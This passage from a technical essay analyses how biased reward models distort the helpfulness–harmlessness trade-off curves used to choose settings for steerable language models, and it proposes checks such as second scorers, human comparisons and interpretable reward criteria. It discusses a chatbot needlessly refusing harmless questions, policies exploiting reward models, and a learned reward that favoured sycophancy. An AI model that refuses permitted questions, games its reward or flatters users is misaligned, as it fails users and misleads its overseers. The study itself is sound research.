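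A third kind of mistake is giving up helpfulness unnecessarily. Suppose a tenth of the questions put to a library's chatbot only sound dangerous, such as which local mushrooms are poisonous. The chatbot answers them at one setting and refuses at another. Each answer adds five points of helpfulness, but the harmlessness model wrongly subtracts six points. Averaged over all questions, the first setting scores 0.5 higher on helpfulness and 0.6 lower on harmlessness. A librarian who values the two equally will choose the second setting and lose half a point of helpfulness without making the chatbot any less harmful.

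Training can produce the same mistake even when the scores are correct. Lee and colleagues varied how often each weighting came up when training a single steerable model. Concentrating on balanced weightings was enough for harmlessness and helpfulness, but it made the front collapse for humour and helpfulness. Training more often near the extremes restored it. A deployer who saw only the collapsed front might accept a loss of humour that different training would have avoided.

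The last error is to miss a real loss. In the Gaussian example where both reward models overrate length and the objectives conflict, the policy at a weight of 0.75 appears to gain 1.03 in harmlessness but actually loses 0.15. The loss can also be in a quality that isn't on the chart, such as factual accuracy, which fell when Lamparth and colleagues penalised length.

### What a better choice can recover

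The deployer in the table loses 0.69 in total, the difference between 4.47 and 3.78. Choosing the wrong setting accounts for 0.38 of this, and better information alone would recover it because the better policy is already available. The other 0.31 comes from faulty training. Even the best setting uses part of its KL budget on length, so no choice of weight can recover this loss. Recovering it requires better reward models and another training run.

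The recoverable part depends on the deployer's values. Write $v$ for the share of value that the deployer puts on helpfulness, so that a ratio of three to one is $v = 0.75$. Maximising the true value over all weightings in this example gives a simple rule for the best weight:

$$w^* = \frac{1+v}{3}$$

The table shows how much of the value attainable with sound reward models each choice delivers:

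| Share of value on helpfulness | Best weight on the proxy front | Best weight in truth | Value delivered by the first | Value delivered by the second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 100% | 100% |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.533 | 96% | 99% |
| 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.583 | 85% | 93% |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.633 | 75% | 86% |
| 1 | 1 | 0.667 | 71% | 82% |

Deployers who value the objectives about equally lose almost nothing, because the length errors nearly cancel at the settings they choose. Those who care mostly about one objective lose the most, and they should all weight the objectives much more evenly than they value them.

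That advice would be wrong if the errors were shared. In the example with shared length errors and conflicting objectives, the same three-to-one deployer finds the highest proxy value at a weight of 0.75, where the true value is 2.06. The best weight is now 1, with a true value of 2.50, because the length bonus is the same at every weight while the true signal gets stronger towards the ends. Sound reward models would have given 3.74, so most of the loss would remain at any weight. A deployer who knows only that the reward models are imperfect therefore can't tell whether to move towards the middle or away from it.

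### A second scorer

The easiest remedy is to score the same responses with a reward model that was not used in training. Eleven settings and 1,354 prompts make 14,894 responses, and scoring them takes little work compared with training the policy.

The second scorer doesn't have to be perfect. Suppose its length errors have the same signs as in the opposed example but are $a$ times as large. The three-to-one deployer who chooses by its scores will pick the weight

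$$w = \frac{7+2a}{12}$$

With no length error, the deployer picks 0.583, the best available setting, and with the full error, 0.75 again. At half the error, the deployer picks 2/3, which is worth 4.04 and recovers about two thirds of the value lost to the wrong setting. A second scorer with the same bias recovers none of that value, and its agreement with the first will make the faulty choice look confirmed.

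A fully independent second scorer is hard to find. *MetaSteer* (2026) notes that steering research typically relies on one frontier model as the judge, and that the judge sometimes belongs to the same model family that supplied the data. Such a judge may favour behaviour typical of that family. Unfamiliar prompts are another risk. *Bradley-Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary* (2025) reports experiments in which leading defences against reward hacking failed when the prompts used to optimize the policy came from a different distribution than the reward model's training data. A second scorer that works on a public test set may likewise fail on a deployer's own traffic.

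An automatic judge's agreement with people is only limited reassurance that its ratings are sound. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (2026), which evaluates methods for steering language models, justifies its automatic judges by an earlier check in which five people each rated 30 responses. The judge's ratings had a correlation of 0.58 with the people's, about the same as the correlation of 0.57 among the people's own ratings. But a shared preference for long answers would also have raised the agreement between the judge and the raters. The check also used only one language model, and it covered how well responses expressed a concept, how well they followed instructions and how well they read, but not how harmless they were.

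### Human comparisons at several settings

People can compare responses from two settings directly, one objective at a time. In the three-to-one example, the proxy scores imply that the policy at 0.75 should win 59% of helpfulness comparisons against the policy at 0.583. Judges who made no errors would prefer it in only about 50%. On harmlessness, they would prefer the policy at 0.583 in 62% of comparisons. These two results would be enough to change the deployer's mind.

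About 385 comparisons give a margin of error of five percentage points, so comparing each of eleven settings with its neighbour on two objectives would take 7,700 judgments. Using the proxy front to choose a region and then having people compare three settings there in pairs takes 2,310. If the proxy's errors are large, though, the best setting may lie outside that region.

Human judges have faults too. For example, they prefer long answers, and reward models learn this preference from them. So engineers should also have judges compare answers of similar length.

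Engineers can learn a lot just by reading the responses. Ba and colleagues had human experts label how images deteriorated as models exploited their rewards. Each reward model led to its own recognisable kind of damage, which stayed much the same across training methods. If the same is true of text, an engineer who has learned what a given reward model's exploits look like could spot them in a small sample of responses at each setting.

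### Reporting what changed along with the scores

A published front would be easier to use if it listed the KL divergence, average response length and stated confidence for each point. In the three-to-one example, the policy at 0.583 lengthens responses by 0.32 standard deviations, and the policy at 0.75 lengthens them by 0.76. A deployer who saw the length increase more than double while the helpfulness score rose by less than a third would have reason to check whether the extra text was useful.

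The KL divergence takes little extra computation to estimate, because training with a penalty already uses the probabilities it depends on. Without the KL divergence, readers can't separate the effect of a weighting from the effect of further training. Length only has to be counted, but confidence is harder to measure because the model has to state how sure it is on questions with known answers.

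These figures have to be calculated from each setting's own responses, because Lamparth and colleagues proved that no fixed set of test responses can show whether a correction has moved a bias elsewhere. The figures can suggest a problem but can't settle whether there is one, and they cover only features that somebody thought to measure.

The same chart should show error bars. Gaebler and colleagues draw 95% confidence bands around their curves, so readers can see which settings differ by more than chance. Branke suggests also withdrawing options whose scores are very uncertain, even if they look undominated, because a person might choose one and find it much worse than its scores suggested. A steerable model's control would then have fewer settings.

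### Tests with a known front

Researchers can check a method on an artificial problem whose true rewards they wrote themselves. Agnihotri, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Objective Preference Optimization*, use two such problems, in which the prompt $x$ and the response $y$ are just numbers between 0 and 1:

| Problem | First reward | Second reward |
|---|---|---|
| A | $e^x + \sqrt{y} - y$ | $-\sin x - y^2$ |
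| B | $(x+y)^2$ | $\log\frac{1+x}{1+y}$ |

In problem A, the first reward is highest at $y = 0.25$ and the second at $y = 0$. Raising $y$ above 0.25 lowers both rewards, so the best trade-offs lie between 0 and 0.25. In problem B, raising $y$ always increases the first reward and decreases the second, so no response dominates another.

The researchers labelled pairs of responses with the Bradley-Terry formula and trained policies with DPO on different selections of the labels. Training on one reward's labels ignored the other reward. Training on a weighted sum favoured one trade-off. Training only on pairs where both labels agreed also missed large parts of the front. This last approach fails on Problem B because the two rewards never favour the same response, so the labels agree only when random noise has changed one of them. Maximising the first reward while keeping the second above a chosen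 limit came close to the true front.

Problem B can also mislead anyone who sweeps the weights. Both rewards curve upwards in $y$, so any weighted sum of them is highest at $y = 0$ or $y = 1$. A policy that gives the single best response will therefore jump from one extreme to the other as the weight changes. A limit on the second reward can select a response in the middle.

These problems test whether a method can find the front when the labels are noisy but unbiased. To test what happens to deployers, researchers would have to add a known bias, such as a bonus for an irrelevant feature, then sweep the weights, pick the setting with the highest proxy value and look up its true value. The calculation for the three-to-one deployer does this on paper. Such artificial tests need few resources and give exact results, but they contain only the errors their designers put in, and the errors of real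 reward models may differ.

### Rewards that people can read

Gaebler and colleagues try to make the faults visible before training. They used a language model to turn Anthropic's published constitution for its Claude models into 329 criteria, such as overstating certainty or giving excessively harsh feedback, and kept the 89 that varied in their experiments. The model to be trained scores each response on every criterion and also ranks the responses according to the constitution. The researchers then fit the weights that best reproduce the rankings. The reward is the weighted sum of the scores, so anyone can look up how much each criterion counts.

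This showed that the fitted weight on sycophancy for Gemma 3 12B was positive, although the constitution discourages sycophancy. A single score would have hidden this error. The researchers replaced the positive weight with a penalty, and the trained model's ratings of a text then depended much less on whether the user claimed to like it. The effect also held for kinds of text that they had left out of training. Some sensitivity remained, which they attribute partly to imprecise grading. If the grader gives the more sycophantic response the lower sycophancy score, even a large penalty favours that response.

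They also added a known amount of bias by changing preference labels to favour gender stereotypes in job recommendations. Policies trained with ordinary reward models picked up more of the bias as the researchers added more, while policies trained with the readable criteria hardly changed. The criteria can show that a model treats men and women differently, but not which group it favours, so the reward could hardly learn a preference for stereotypes.

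The main benefit for a deployer choosing a setting is that an unwanted incentive has a name and a weight, but the drawbacks are considerable. A grader has to judge 89 criteria, whereas a reward model gives one number, and the grader's errors go into the reward. In these experiments the grader was the same model that the researchers trained, although they used a different model to produce the curves. Behaviour that no criterion covers remains uncontrolled, and the policy may exploit it. Gaebler and colleagues trained on the best responses from a fixed set, so they could not observe what a policy would do under stronger optimization. Mahmoud and colleagues trained a policy directly on written criteria, and its answers grew longer while independent judges rated them lower overall.

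### When a flawed curve is good enough

A deployer can choose the right setting from inaccurate scores if the scores still put the settings in the right order. For two settings, the difference in proxy value is the true difference plus the difference between their errors. The order is therefore correct whenever the errors differ by less than the true values do, or differ in the same direction. An error that adds the same amount to every setting doesn't change the order.

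The opposed example passes this test more often than one might expect. For the three-to-one deployer, five evenly spaced settings have these values:

| Weight on helpfulness | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proxy value | −1 | 0.76 | 4 | 5.29 | 5 |
| True value | 1 | 2.27 | 4 | 3.78 | 3 |

The proxy values put eight of the ten possible pairs of settings in the right order. However, the deployer's choice depends on the order of 0.5 and 0.75, which is one of the two wrong pairs. The deployer therefore loses 0.22, or about 5% of the value of the best of these settings. With shared errors, nine of the ten pairs are in the right order, but the choice again depends on the wrong one, and the loss is 17%.

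A flawed curve is a fair guide to broad decisions, such as ruling out the harmlessness end for someone who mainly wants helpfulness. It is also useful when the length, KL divergence and style of responses hardly vary across the settings, because the errors then probably hardly vary either. It is least reliable for choosing between neighbouring settings near the top, where the true differences are small.

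However, many deployers don't simply want the highest value. A hospital might accept any setting at least as harmless as its current model, then choose the most helpful of those. This rule depends on the harmlessness scores themselves, not just on how they rank the settings, so a length bonus in those scores can let unsafe settings pass.
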